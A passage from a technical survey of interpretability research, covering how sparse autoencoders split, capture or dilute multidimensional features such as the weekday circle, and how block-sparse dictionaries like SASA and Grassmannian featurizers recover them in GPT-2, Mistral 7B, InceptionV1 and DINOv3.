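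The theorem covers only the L1 penalty and a single feature with values spread evenly over a sphere, and it assumes the best possible coefficients for each input. Dalili and Mahdavi state that it doesn't establish that TopK training must end in a fragmented dictionary. TopK training does create some pressure to split a circle, because each atom used for the circle is unavailable for other features, but nobody has proved that this pressure is enough to cause splitting.

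### How many atoms one feature can absorb

If extra atoms keep lowering the loss on a common feature, a larger autoencoder might spend them there instead of on rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treated this as a budgeting problem. Feature i is active on a fraction p_i of inputs and causes a loss L_i(n_i) when it has n_i atoms. The autoencoder has N atoms in total and minimises

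p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, with n₁ + n₂ + … = N

An on-or-off feature needs one atom, and a second one brings no benefit. If all features were like this, N atoms would find the N most common features. For feature manifolds, Michaud and colleagues assumed that the loss falls gradually, as n^(−β), and that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−(1+α)). The outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

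- If α < β, the number of features found grows in proportion to N.
- If β < α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of atoms that lead to a new feature tends to zero.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, an autoencoder with ten times as many atoms finds only about five times as many features. Even a single manifold can greatly reduce the number of features found. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold, all the others were on-or-off features and β was far below α, an autoencoder with 100 million atoms found only 3 million features.

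Whether real autoencoders behave like this depends on the shape of real features. Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on hollow spheres, whose points are all the same distance from the origin. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05 and the loss had not levelled off even at 10,000 atoms. When they let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling after about two atoms per dimension. The second case is probably more realistic, since the weekday circle that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 is closer to a cone. Its first principal component tracks how strongly the feature is active, and the circle appears in the second and third.

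This seems to contradict the L1 theorem, under which extra directions have an advantage at every distance large enough relative to λ. The encoder probably explains the discrepancy. It activates an atom when the input's projection onto some direction passes a fixed threshold. If all points are equally far from the origin, the threshold picks out an arc of the circle. If the distance varies, a point far from the origin but at a wide angle to that direction can have the same projection as a closely aligned point near the origin, so no threshold isolates the arc. The theorem doesn't account for this because it assumes ideal coefficients.

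The estimate of α is even shakier. In Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of autoencoders, the frequency of atoms falls with their rank as a power law with an exponent of −0.57 to −0.74, from which Michaud and colleagues infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the exponent is −(1+α), so these values would make α negative, which the model doesn't allow.

Michaud and colleagues also checked whether atoms crowd together, since thousands of atoms on one low-dimensional manifold should have near neighbours with almost the same direction. Few atoms in the Gemma Scope autoencoders had such neighbours. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 atoms whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour exceeded 0.97, but in the one dictionary they examined, these neighbours were never active. This is decent evidence against large numbers of atoms accumulating on a few circles. It doesn't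 rule out ordinary splitting, since 24 atoms spaced evenly around a circle are 15 degrees apart and have a similarity of 0.966, just below that threshold. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders are in the harmful regime.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues asked what trained autoencoders actually do with feature manifolds, and distinguished these outcomes:

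- **Capture:** a small fixed group of atoms, no larger than the manifold's span dimension, rebuilds every point on it to within a small error.
- **Shattering:** each atom covers its own region of the manifold, and the sets of atoms active in different regions barely overlap.
- **Dilution:** several atoms are active at every point and the sets overlap heavily, but no group as small as the span dimension rebuilds the whole manifold.

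If an autoencoder captured the weekday circle, the same few atoms would be active for every day, with different coefficients. If it shattered the circle, each day would have its own atom. If it diluted the circle, a dozen or more atoms might cover it, with several active on any one day. The definition of capture is slightly too strict for circles, because two atoms with non-negative coefficients cannot represent points all the way around the origin. A centred circle needs at least three.

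All of these can give a low reconstruction error. The coefficients still contain the geometry, but under shattering or dilution a researcher can see it only by looking at the right atoms together. This would explain why steering a model with a single atom often works badly. Increasing one coefficient moves the activation vector in a straight line off the curve, whereas moving to another day would require changing several coefficients at once.

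Bhalla and colleagues also proved that a dictionary captures a manifold if k of its atoms span the manifold's subspace and no two atoms in the whole dictionary have a similarity above 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. The proof assumes an idealised method for choosing coefficients, better than a real encoder. For a plane, k = 2 and the limit is 1/3. Any three lines in a plane include a pair at 60 degrees or less, with a similarity of at least 1/2 in absolute value, so a single redundant atom in the plane removes the guarantee. The L1 argument is a reason to expect such atoms.

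Bhalla and colleagues built a synthetic test from 48 known manifolds, with six variants each of eight shapes (circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments). Each observation was the sum of points from four manifolds in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 atoms on two million observations and varied the number of active atoms from 3 to 25. To score how well an autoencoder captured a manifold, they chose the few atoms whose directions best explained it, rebuilt the manifold from those atoms alone, and measured how much of its variance the reconstruction recovered.

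With few active atoms, unrelated manifolds shared atoms and each manifold was shattered. At intermediate settings, compact groups of atoms spanned the individual subspaces. With many active atoms, redundant atoms were active at each point, which diluted the representation. The best setting is less clear because two measures favored different numbers of active atoms. The capture score peaked at about 4, although the four manifolds in each observation need about ten coordinates in total, while the groups were easiest to recover from joint activity at about 8 to 16.

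In a language model, nobody can tune the number of active atoms to fit every feature. Bhalla and colleagues trained autoencoders on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using 500 million tokens. They compared five types: L1-penalised, TopK, BatchTopK (which shares the budget of active atoms across a batch of inputs), JumpReLU (which gives each atom a learned threshold) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). The test manifolds included weekdays, years, ages, temperatures and colours. The more atoms they allowed for a manifold, the more of its variance they recovered, and the gains levelled off only well beyond its span dimension. They conclude that current autoencoders are in the dilution regime.

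The atoms for years are an example of dilution. Some were active every ten years and so encoded the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Each atom's activation had one or more smooth peaks, and many atoms overlapped. Bhalla and colleagues compare this to the brain's place cells, which are each active in one part of an animal's surroundings and specify its location only together.

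They also compared different autoencoders. The directions of the atoms matched poorly across autoencoders, but when they restricted the comparison to points on a single manifold, the coefficients gave strongly matching geometry. This is good evidence that the manifold is a property of the model's activations, and that how the atoms divide it depends on the autoencoder.

Dalili and Mahdavi found the same kind of spread in an autoencoder that Engels and colleagues had trained on Mistral 7B, another open model. They selected 77 atoms that responded to month names. The 12 atoms that contributed most to the month ring accounted for only 28% of the activity in this set. They also grouped atoms with similar directions and divided the number of atoms in each group by the number of dimensions that held 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 1.67 in Mistral 7B and 2.18 in GPT-2, so the typical group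 was only modestly redundant.

### Regrouping atoms by direction

If an autoencoder has already split a feature, a researcher can try to put the pieces back together. Engels and colleagues did this with the atoms' directions. Their reasoning was that an autoencoder with enough atoms will cover an irreducible plane with many of them, and that neighbours will then have high cosine similarity, meaning that the angle between them is small. Atoms from unrelated features should be nearly perpendicular. The procedure has three steps:

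1. Cluster the atoms by pairwise similarity.
2. For each cluster, run the autoencoder on a large set of activation vectors and set the coefficients of all other atoms to zero. Skip any vector for which no atom in the cluster is active.
3. Apply PCA to the partial reconstructions and inspect the planes formed by neighbouring components, either by eye or with the separability and mixture indices.

On synthetic data with two circles in perpendicular planes, this method recovered both circles almost exactly. In GPT-2, Engels and colleagues divided about 25,000 atoms from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected about half of them. They found circles for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. The Mistral 7B autoencoder had 65,536 atoms, too many for the same clustering algorithm, so they instead linked each atom to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with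 a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. This gave about 2,700 clusters. They inspected about 2,000 of these and found circles for the days and months.

In the Mistral circles for days and months, tokens for "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between December and January. If every day and month had a separate feature, there would be no particular reason to expect this.

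The method depends on a similarity threshold. If the threshold is low, nearly all atoms merge into one cluster, and if it is high, every atom is alone. Engels and colleagues found a fairly wide range of intermediate thresholds at which the weekday cluster remained. Evenly spaced atoms on a circle have a similarity of at least 0.5 with their neighbours only if there are six or more of them. With five, the similarity is 0.31. The method therefore works only if the autoencoder has split the feature. It would miss a plane that the autoencoder captures well, because the atoms that span the plane can be perpendicular.

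*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces pairwise similarity with k-subspace clustering, which works like k-means but assigns each atom to the nearest low-dimensional subspace instead of the nearest point. Two perpendicular atoms can then belong to the same cluster. This helps only when there are more atoms than the subspace has dimensions, since any two atoms lie in some common plane. If two atoms capture a plane perfectly, their directions contain no evidence that they belong together. Cluster sizes can also be a problem, and *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), which clustered atoms by cosine similarity to extract subspaces, reports very uneven ones.

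### Regrouping atoms by joint activity

Bhalla and colleagues argue that membership in a manifold is a matter of which atoms are active together, and not of where they point. Raw counts of joint activity are misleading, because an atom that is active almost everywhere coincides with everything, and two atoms may coincide only because both tend to accompany a third. They therefore fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each atom i has a state s_i, which is +1 when it is active and −1 when it is not, and the model gives each pattern of states the probability

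p(s) ∝ exp( Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i )

where the first sum runs over pairs of atoms. The number h_i accounts for how often atom i is active overall. The coupling J_ij measures the direct link between two atoms, and it is zero exactly when they are independent given the states of all the others. A positive coupling means that the atoms tend to be active together, and a negative one that they tend to exclude each other.

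The signs of the couplings within a group indicate how the autoencoder has represented the manifold. The couplings are mostly positive under capture, because the same atoms are active at every point, and mostly negative under shattering. Dilution gives a mixture, with positive couplings between neighbouring atoms on a circle and negative couplings between atoms on opposite sides. To find groups, Bhalla and colleagues look for sets of atoms with strong couplings of either sign and keep those whose coefficients vary along only a few principal components.

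Bhalla and colleagues compared this with four other measures on weekdays, colours and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B, using the three best atoms for each. The Ising couplings and the conditional probability of joint activity separated the three groups most clearly, while cosine similarity and the correlation between coefficients did not separate them. The test used only nine atoms, and it may understate how well cosine similarity works. Elsewhere in the paper, they pick atoms one at a time by how much of the remaining variance each explains, which favours atoms that point in different directions. If they chose these nine the same way, the selection partly caused the low similarity within each group.

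The Ising method, applied without labels to a BatchTopK autoencoder with 32,768 atoms, recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group the researchers had not looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. For a known manifold, projecting the original activation vectors onto the span of the group's atoms showed the shape more faithfully than the autoencoder's partial reconstruction did. The dictionary can therefore help locate a subspace even when its coefficients describe the activations within it poorly.

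Joint activity cannot distinguish a cleanly shattered circle from exclusive features such as dog breeds, so only the directions of the circle's atoms can show that they share a plane. Engels and colleagues suggested linking two atoms if they have similar directions or are active on many of the same inputs. This rule would detect capture and dilution but could miss a shattered circle with few atoms.

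Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the normal state of current autoencoders, but it is also the hardest case for their method of regrouping atoms. Mixed signs produce no clean groups, and an atom that helps represent several manifolds blurs the boundaries between them. They describe regrouping as a workaround until researchers have dictionaries whose basic units are geometric objects rather than directions.

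## Dictionaries whose basic unit is a block of directions

Instead of regrouping atoms after training, researchers can fix the groups beforehand. A block is a small group of atoms that switch on or off together, and its span is one subspace. Training limits the number of active blocks but leaves the coefficients inside an active block free. Researchers call this constraint block sparsity or group sparsity, and statisticians developed it for regression about twenty years ago. An autoencoder trained this way could give the weekday plane to one block of two atoms. The block would be active whenever a text mentions a day, and its two coefficients would locate the day on the circle.

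### The group lasso

A regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of variables. The lasso adds an L1 penalty on the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero and so selects variables. It treats every weight separately, although several weights sometimes belong together. If five on-or-off variables record which region a person lives in, an analyst wants to keep all five or none. Ming Yuan and Yi Lin solved this problem in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables* (2006). Their group lasso penalises the length of each group of weights. Leaving out a factor that adjusts for group size, the penalty is

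λ · (‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖ + … + ‖z_G‖)

where z_g is the list of weights in group g, and ‖z_g‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squares. If every group has one member, this is the ordinary lasso.

The simplest case shows how the penalty works. Suppose a block would have the value p_g without any penalty, and we look for the z_g that minimises ½‖p_g − z_g‖² + θ‖z_g‖. The penalty depends only on length, so the best z_g points in the same direction as p_g. Its best length is ‖p_g‖ − θ, or zero if that is negative. This gives the block soft-threshold:

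z_g = max(1 − θ/‖p_g‖, 0) · p_g

On the weekday circle, Tuesday is the unit vector (0.62, 0.78). With θ = 0.5, the block soft-threshold halves both coordinates and leaves the angle at 51.4 degrees. An ordinary lasso would subtract 0.5 from each coordinate, giving (0.12, 0.28), which lies at 66 degrees, about 15 degrees closer to Wednesday.

### Why the penalty should depend only on length

The axes inside a block are arbitrary because of rotation freedom. The absolute values of Monday's coordinates, (1.00, 0.00), add up to 1.00, and Tuesday's add up to 1.40. If we rotate the axes by 51.4 degrees, Tuesday's sum becomes 1.00 and Monday's becomes 1.40, although the feature has not changed. A penalty on the feature itself must stay the same under every rotation. A rotation can carry any point to any other point at the same distance from the origin, so such a penalty can depend only on that distance,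 which is the length of the block's coordinate vector.

Fel and colleagues reach the same conclusion by asking which penalty follows from an explicit account of how activations arise. They adopt the model of Bhalla and colleagues, in which an activation vector is a sum of points on a few manifolds out of many. They add the assumption that each manifold lies in a subspace of b dimensions, with b much smaller than d. This gives the same kind of sum as the superposition formula of Engels and colleagues, with added noise:

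x = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + D_G z_G + noise

Here D_g has b perpendicular columns of length one, and z_g holds the block's coordinates.

Suppose that each block is active with probability π, independently of the others. When it is active, its coordinates are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of volume V, and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². We want the most probable coordinates, given x. The logarithm of their probability has two parts that matter:

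- The noise contributes −‖x − ΣD_g z_g‖² / 2σ², which favours a good reconstruction.
- Each inactive block contributes log(1 − π), and each active block contributes log π − log V, wherever in the ball its coordinates lie.

Apart from the reconstruction, then, only the number of active blocks affects the result. Changing the sign and multiplying by σ² gives the quantity to minimise:

½‖x − ΣD_g z_g‖² + λ · (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log(V(1 − π)/π)

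This is the objective of a sparse autoencoder with blocks in place of atoms. The formula for λ sensibly requires stronger evidence before a rarer block becomes active. The exact value of λ means little, because V, and therefore the balance between the two terms, depends on the units of measurement. Other distributions inside the block lead to similar penalties. A Gaussian adds a term for the squared length, and a density that falls exponentially with length gives the group lasso.

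The derivation assumes that every position in the ball is equally likely, whereas a circle occupies only a thin ring. Block sparsity can therefore find the plane that contains the weekdays, but it does not favour a circle over a filled disc, so a researcher has to work out the shape afterwards from the coordinates.

### Three block-sparse featurizers

Finding the exact minimum would require a search through combinations of blocks, which is impractical for a large dictionary. Fel and colleagues approximate it with three autoencoders, which they call block-sparse featurizers. Two of them use the top-k block projection Π_k, which keeps the k blocks of greatest length and sets all the others to zero:

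Π_k(p)_g = p_g if ‖p_g‖ is among the k greatest block lengths, and 0 otherwise

If three blocks have the values (0.6, 0.8), (0.9, 0) and (0.1, 0.2) and k = 1, the projection keeps the first block whole, because it has the greatest length, 1. An ordinary TopK autoencoder with two active atoms would instead keep the 0.8 and the 0.9, which would mix two features and change the first one's angle from 53 to 90 degrees.

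The three designs share the decoder, which multiplies the coefficients z by the matrix of atoms D, and they differ in how they compute z:

- **Vanilla:** z = Π_k(Ex + c). The encoder matrix E, the offset c and the atoms are all free to vary, except that training limits the size of each block's atoms. Without this limit, the lengths that Π_k compares could drift.
- **Grassmannian:** z = Π_k(γDᵀx). The atoms in a block are perpendicular and have length one, and the encoder reuses them, so that encoding is a projection onto each block's subspace. A single learned number γ corrects the overall scale. (A Grassmannian is the set of all subspaces of a given dimension.)
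- **Group Lasso:** z is the block soft-threshold of Ex + c, with a learned threshold for each block. Training adds the group lasso penalty to the reconstruction error, so the number of active blocks varies from input to input.

None of the three applies a ReLU, which would limit a block of two perpendicular atoms to a quarter of its plane. On the weekday circle, that quarter contains only Monday and Tuesday.

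### SASA and SMixAE

Dalili and Mahdavi independently designed the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA) for language models. It computes block values with a linear encoder and keeps the s longest, much as the Vanilla design does. Dalili and Mahdavi add a penalty that lets a block use fewer dimensions than it has atoms:

λ · (‖D₁E₁‖\* + ‖D₂E₂‖\* + …)

The matrix D_g E_g maps an activation vector to the block's contribution to the reconstruction. Its singular values measure how strongly it acts along each of its main directions, and the nuclear norm ‖·‖\* is their sum. The penalty pushes the smaller singular values towards zero, and the block loses a dimension for each one that reaches zero.

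Dalili and Mahdavi proved that this objective keeps a feature in one block in an idealised case. The case has a single feature, whose values are spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in d_i dimensions. Each input activates one block, and blocks have at least d_i atoms. If λ is positive but below t²/d_i, every optimal solution sends almost all values to the same block, and that block spans exactly the feature's subspace. Without the nuclear norm, two blocks that each handled half of the sphere would reconstruct it as well as one block could. The nuclear norm rules out this split because the second block adds its own singular values to the penalty without improving the reconstruction.

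The theorem does not extend to several features at once, because the encoder must then also pick the right blocks. An older result guarantees that a step-by-step search finds s active blocks in a known dictionary if s < ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the largest cosine between directions in two different blocks. For ten active blocks, μ must be below about 0.053. Dalili and Mahdavi measured the largest cosine between pairs of blocks among the 500 most active blocks of a SASA dictionary with ten active blocks, and the median was 0.131. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the dictionaries that SASA learns, although the encoder may still choose well in practice.

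Francel's *SMixAE* (2026) builds multidimensional units differently. As Fel and colleagues describe it, the network computes a long list of values, applies a leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them), and divides the results among many "experts". Each expert compresses its share to a few numbers. The network keeps the experts whose compressed codes are the longest vectors across a whole batch of inputs, and each of these contributes to the reconstruction.

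| Method | Selection of blocks | Encoder | Additional constraint or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | k longest for each input | linear | size limit on each block's atoms |
| Grassmannian | k longest for each input | projection onto the block | perpendicular atoms in each block |
| Group Lasso | learned length threshold | linear | sum of block lengths |
| SASA | s longest | linear | sum of nuclear norms |
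| SMixAE | longest across a batch | leaky ReLU, then compression | none of the above |

### Recovering known shapes

Fel and colleagues compared the designs on artificial data whose underlying shapes were known. They placed 128 shapes in a 128-dimensional space, half of them line segments and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each of 300,000 training points was the sum of one point from each of four shapes, without noise. For every shape, they found the block whose activity best predicted whether that shape was present, and measured how much of the shape's variance this block alone reconstructed. They allowed the ordinary TopK autoencoder as many atoms per shape as the shape's span has dimensions.

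| Method | Share of variance recovered (R²) |
|---|---|
| Least squares with the true subspaces | 0.99 |
| Vanilla, Grassmannian and Group Lasso | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| SMixAE | 0.71 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.53 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 0.38 |

The last method, which *From Directions to Regions* (2026) applied to language models, assigns each activation vector to one region with its own centre and local directions. It scores poorly here because every point is a sum of four shapes. Fel and colleagues raised its score to 0.88 by summing contributions from several regions. They raised SMixAE's score to 0.85 by removing the leaky ReLU and choosing the longest blocks separately for each input. These results are better evidence for block sparsity than the ranking is, because the scores rose when the suspected cause was changed.

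The conditions suited block methods very well because the data followed the assumed model exactly and Fel and colleagues reported each method at its best setting. For the Vanilla design, this was four active blocks, the true number of shapes in each point. Dalili and Mahdavi's synthetic test included features that fit the block size less well. With 32 active coefficients, SASA recovered 83% of the variance of 16-dimensional features, against 47% for TopK. For 12-dimensional features, however, SASA recovered 84% and TopK 94%. Each input contained four features, and a 12-dimensional feature needs two blocks of eight atoms, but SASA could activate only four blocks.

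### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, allows a test on a real network where researchers already knew roughly what to expect. In 2020 Cammarata and colleagues described a family of its neurons that each respond to curves at one orientation. Gorton later trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and found atoms for many of the orientations that no neuron covered, but each atom still responded only to a narrow range of angles.

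In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun trained a Grassmannian featurizer with 16 atoms per block and found a single block that was active for curves at every orientation. They rotated an artificial curve through 360 degrees and recorded the block's contribution at each angle. The contribution traced a closed loop, which they split into harmonics. The first harmonic goes round a circle once per full turn of the curve and accounts for 59% of the variance. The second goes round twice, so it has the same value when the curve is turned by 180 degrees, and accounts for 18%. The third goes round three times and accounts for 12%. They connect the second harmonic to the older puzzle of why some curve neurons respond the same way every 180 degrees.

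Enough harmonics can describe any closed loop, so Fel and colleagues checked whether these came from noise or from the method. They fed the same block a pure circle plus random noise, with as much energy outside the circle as in the real data. The second and third harmonics then each received about 0.04% of the variance. The harmonics are therefore real properties of the network's response, but they may not be separate symmetries the network has learned. A group of neurons that each respond to a narrow range of angles would also produce higher harmonics, because its response is not a single smooth wave. Settling this would require removing one harmonic and seeing what changes in later layers.

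The result does show that the long list of curve atoms came from the autoencoder, which had split a single loop.

### SASA on GPT-2

Blocks suit vision models because lighting, position and orientation vary continuously. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would be the wrong assumption if applied directly to language, much as single directions are for manifolds, because features of text may be hierarchical or unfold over time. Dalili and Mahdavi test block sparsity on language.

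SASA was trained on the activations of GPT-2 at layer 7, with 4,096 blocks of six atoms and 20 active blocks per token. For comparison, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders were trained with the same 24,576 atoms, 120 active atoms and 300 million tokens of text.

| Measure | Best ordinary autoencoder | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption, mean (lower is better) | 21.7% | 11.3% |
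| Family absorption, mean (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Prediction of the family member | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| CE score | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Automatic interpretation score | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Absorption occurs when an atom for a general feature is weak or inactive on inputs where it should be active, because other atoms encode part of that feature. An atom for "begins with S" might be inactive on "short" because the atom for "short" already includes that information. The first-letter benchmark measures how much of a letter's representation lies outside its main atoms. Dalili and Mahdavi extended the test to ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and colours.

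SASA's improvement on first letters depends on the settings. BatchTopK had less absorption than SASA, 9.1% against 10.7%, when the number of active coefficients was halved to 60. SASA's improvement on families is more consistent, but it is partly due to the scoring, which treats one atom as a unit for an ordinary autoencoder and a whole block as a unit for SASA. A larger unit covers a family more easily. In a smaller dictionary of 12,288 atoms, mean family absorption fell from 51% to 5% as the block size grew from two to eight. First-letter absorption, which scores coefficients one at a time, showed no such trend.

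The prediction test is fairer because it gives every method the same number of atoms. For each family, Dalili and Mahdavi chose the units that best detected it, up to six atoms in total. They trained a linear classifier to predict the member, such as the weekday, from the coefficients of those units. SASA reached 86.2%, and the best ordinary autoencoder reached 68.9%. With 24 atoms, they reached 94.8% and 86.7%. The ordinary autoencoder therefore still contains much of the information about the member but spreads it over more atoms, as expected from feature splitting.

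SASA's reconstructions were worse, however. The CE score measures how well GPT-2 predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the activation vector. The original activations score 100%, and setting them to zero scores 0%. The fall from 99.7% to 98.7% means that SASA's shortfall from 100% was about four times as large. The score fell further as the blocks grew. In the dictionaries of 12,288 atoms with 120 active coefficients, it was 99.5% for TopK, 99.0% for SASA with blocks of two, and 98.4% with blocks of eight. This suggests that many features of GPT-2 need only one or two dimensions, since a block of eight atoms uses eight of the 120 coefficients even if the feature needs just one.

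SASA's blocks were also harder to describe in words. In the automatic interpretation test, a language model writes an explanation of a unit from passages that activate it, then uses the explanation to predict which new passages will activate it. SASA scored 83.2%, against 86.3% to 88.4% for the others. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a block combining several related values is harder to summarise in one description.

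A six-atom block in the GPT-2 dictionary responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the block. Engels and colleagues had found separate circles for days, months and years in the same layer of the same model. The block may therefore contain several smaller features rather than one irreducible feature. This is a general risk of block sparsity, because putting features that rarely occur together in one block leaves other blocks free for other features.

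### SASA on Mistral 7B

On layer 8 of Mistral 7B, SASA had a mean first-letter absorption of 25.9%, against 66.1% for the autoencoder that Engels and colleagues had published. This comparison is weaker than the one on GPT-2 because the published autoencoder had twice as many atoms and about 285 active atoms per token, while SASA had 80 active coefficients. Absorption generally rose with the number of active coefficients in the GPT-2 tests, so some of the difference probably comes from the published autoencoder's higher number. The months formed a complete ring in calendar order inside a single SASA block.

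Dalili and Mahdavi then tested whether Mistral 7B depends on these blocks. They chose the block that best separated month names from other words, and did the same for weekdays. Their prompts had the form "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on", and they measured the total probability the model gave to weekday names as the next token. In one experiment, they took the activation vector at "Monday" and removed the part that lay in the block's subspace. In the other, they replaced the name with an unrelated noun such as "lamp" and added twice the block's average contribution for weekday names.

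| Intervention | Month names | Weekday names |
|---|---|---|
| *Removal:* none | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Chosen block | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Next-best block for the same concept | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Block for the other concept | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| Random subspace | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| *Addition:* none | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Chosen block | 78.7% | 80.1% |
| Next-best block for the same concept | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| Block for the other concept | 7.2% | 8.7% |
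| Random direction | 5.9% | 5.9% |

Subtracting a random vector of the same length as the removed component also had almost no effect, so the size of the change doesn't explain the result. Adding the month vector worked even in unsuitable contexts. In sentences that call for a weekday, such as "The class meets on", it raised the probability of month names from 0.6% to 56.8%.

These results are good evidence that the blocks carry information about months and weekdays that the model uses, but they don't show that the model uses a circle. The measure adds up the probabilities of all twelve months or all seven days, so it cannot detect a change from Monday to Thursday. The added vector is an average over many names and therefore a single direction, which an atom of an ordinary autoencoder might supply equally well, but Dalili and Mahdavi didn't include one in this comparison. About half of the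 probability remained after the removal, so the model must also have had the information elsewhere.

### Choosing the block size by description length

Reconstruction error can't tell a researcher how large the blocks should be, because it keeps falling as blocks grow. Fel and colleagues therefore count the bits needed to transmit an activation vector to a fixed precision. The total has four parts:

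- the list of active blocks
- the coordinates inside those blocks
- the residual, meaning whatever the reconstruction misses
- a share of the cost of sending the dictionary itself, spread over all the tokens

The number of bits needed to specify which k of G blocks are active is log₂ of the number of possible choices. With SASA's settings on GPT-2, specifying 20 active blocks out of 4,096 takes about 179 bits, while specifying 120 active atoms out of 24,576 takes about 1,089 bits. A block and an atom each take about 9 bits to specify, but a block covers six directions.

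Both codes then transmit 120 coefficients. SASA's can be negative, which adds up to one bit each if the ordinary autoencoder's cannot, so SASA still saves at least 790 of the 910 bits. The ordinary autoencoder's longer list lets it combine any 120 atoms, which shortens the residual if the model's features are mostly single directions. SASA's reconstruction is worse, so the residual matters, and the 179 bits alone don't prove that SASA's description is shorter overall.

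As a block grows, the residual shrinks but the coordinates take more bits to encode. A coordinate with variance σ², sent with an error of δ, takes about ½·log₂(σ²/δ) bits, so one whose variance is 16 times the allowed error takes 2 bits. The best block size balances the two effects and depends on δ, which Fel and colleagues chose by experiment. They gradually coarsened the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, and tested how well simple classifiers still worked on them. Results on image classification and segmentation (labelling each part of an image) hardly got worse until the error reached about 20% of the variance. Estimating depth required an error of 10% or less.

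Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurizers on DINOv3 with blocks of 1 to 32 atoms. At the 20% error level, the Grassmannian design gave the shortest descriptions with blocks of two to four atoms, and these were shorter than the descriptions from single directions at every dictionary size and every number of active blocks. The best block size fell slightly as the dictionary grew. For the Vanilla design, the best size was between one and three, so blocks had no advantage in some settings. Fel and colleagues note that description length changes little near the best block size and that they tested only a few sizes, so they trust the overall trend more than any particular number.

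A single best block size for the whole dictionary also doesn't show that features differ in how many dimensions they need. The first three harmonics of the InceptionV1 curve take six dimensions, two each, so a three-atom block would have to leave out part of the curve or share it with other blocks. But a six-atom block in GPT-2 represented days, months, years and seasons together.

SASA's nuclear norm penalty is meant to let the dimension vary from block to block. Dalili and Mahdavi tested it on artificial features of one to eight dimensions, with ten atoms in every block. The penalty reduced the average number of dimensions used by blocks matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2. The blocks for eight-dimensional features barely changed, from 8.1 to 7.9, and the variance explained fell from 98.3% to 97.2%. Even with the penalty, the number of dimensions in a trained block is therefore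 an unreliable guide to the number in the feature.

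## Dividing activation space without labels, by coordinates and by region

A block-sparse dictionary contains far more blocks than could be mutually orthogonal, and each token activates only a few of them. Other methods divide activation space without a sparse dictionary. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn divide it into about a dozen orthogonal subspaces and describe every token by its component in each. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran and colleagues group activation vectors into thousands of regions and fit a low-dimensional subspace to each region.

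### Neighbor distance minimization

Elhage and colleagues attributed superposition to sparsity. Huang and Hahn think mutual exclusiveness is the more basic condition. Features that often occur together interfere if they share dimensions, so training pushes their directions apart, but features that never occur together can share dimensions with little interference. Exclusive features are common in language. If the previous token is "the", it can't be any other token, and if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it isn't Bob. Huang and Hahn call a set of mutually exclusive features a feature group and assume that different groups are independent. A network with such features should give each group its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, and superpose the group's features inside it.

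They tested this on a small network that compresses 40 features into 12 dimensions and reconstructs them. The features formed two groups of 20. On each input, a group had no active feature 25% of the time. Otherwise, one randomly chosen feature in the group was active, with a strength between 0 and 1. The trained network encoded each group in five dimensions, and every direction in one group was perpendicular to every direction in the other.

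In a real model the features are unknown, so the method must find the subspaces from the activation vectors alone. Suppose that in a three-dimensional space one group has three features in the horizontal plane and another has two features on the vertical axis. Every activation vector is the sum of one point from each group. The vectors' projections onto the horizontal plane fall on three lines, and each point has close neighbours. Their projections onto a plane that mixes the two groups spread over the whole plane, and the nearest neighbour is farther away. The correct division into subspaces therefore gives shorter distances between neighbours.

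Neighbor distance minimization (NDM) searches for this cut as follows:

1. Multiply every activation vector by an orthogonal d × d matrix R, which rotates or reflects the space, and cut the d resulting coordinates into equal groups. For GPT-2, each group starts with 32 coordinates.
2. For each vector and each group of coordinates, find the nearest other vector, using only the coordinates in that group. A vector can have a different neighbour in every group.
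3. Adjust R by gradient descent to shorten these distances, while keeping it orthogonal.
4. At regular intervals, estimate the mutual information between every pair of groups and divide it by the pair's total number of coordinates. Merge pairs above a threshold and continue training. Stop when no pair exceeds the threshold.

The quantity that R minimises is

(1/N) · Σ_s Σ_n ‖ĥ_n^(s) − ĥ_n\*^(s)‖

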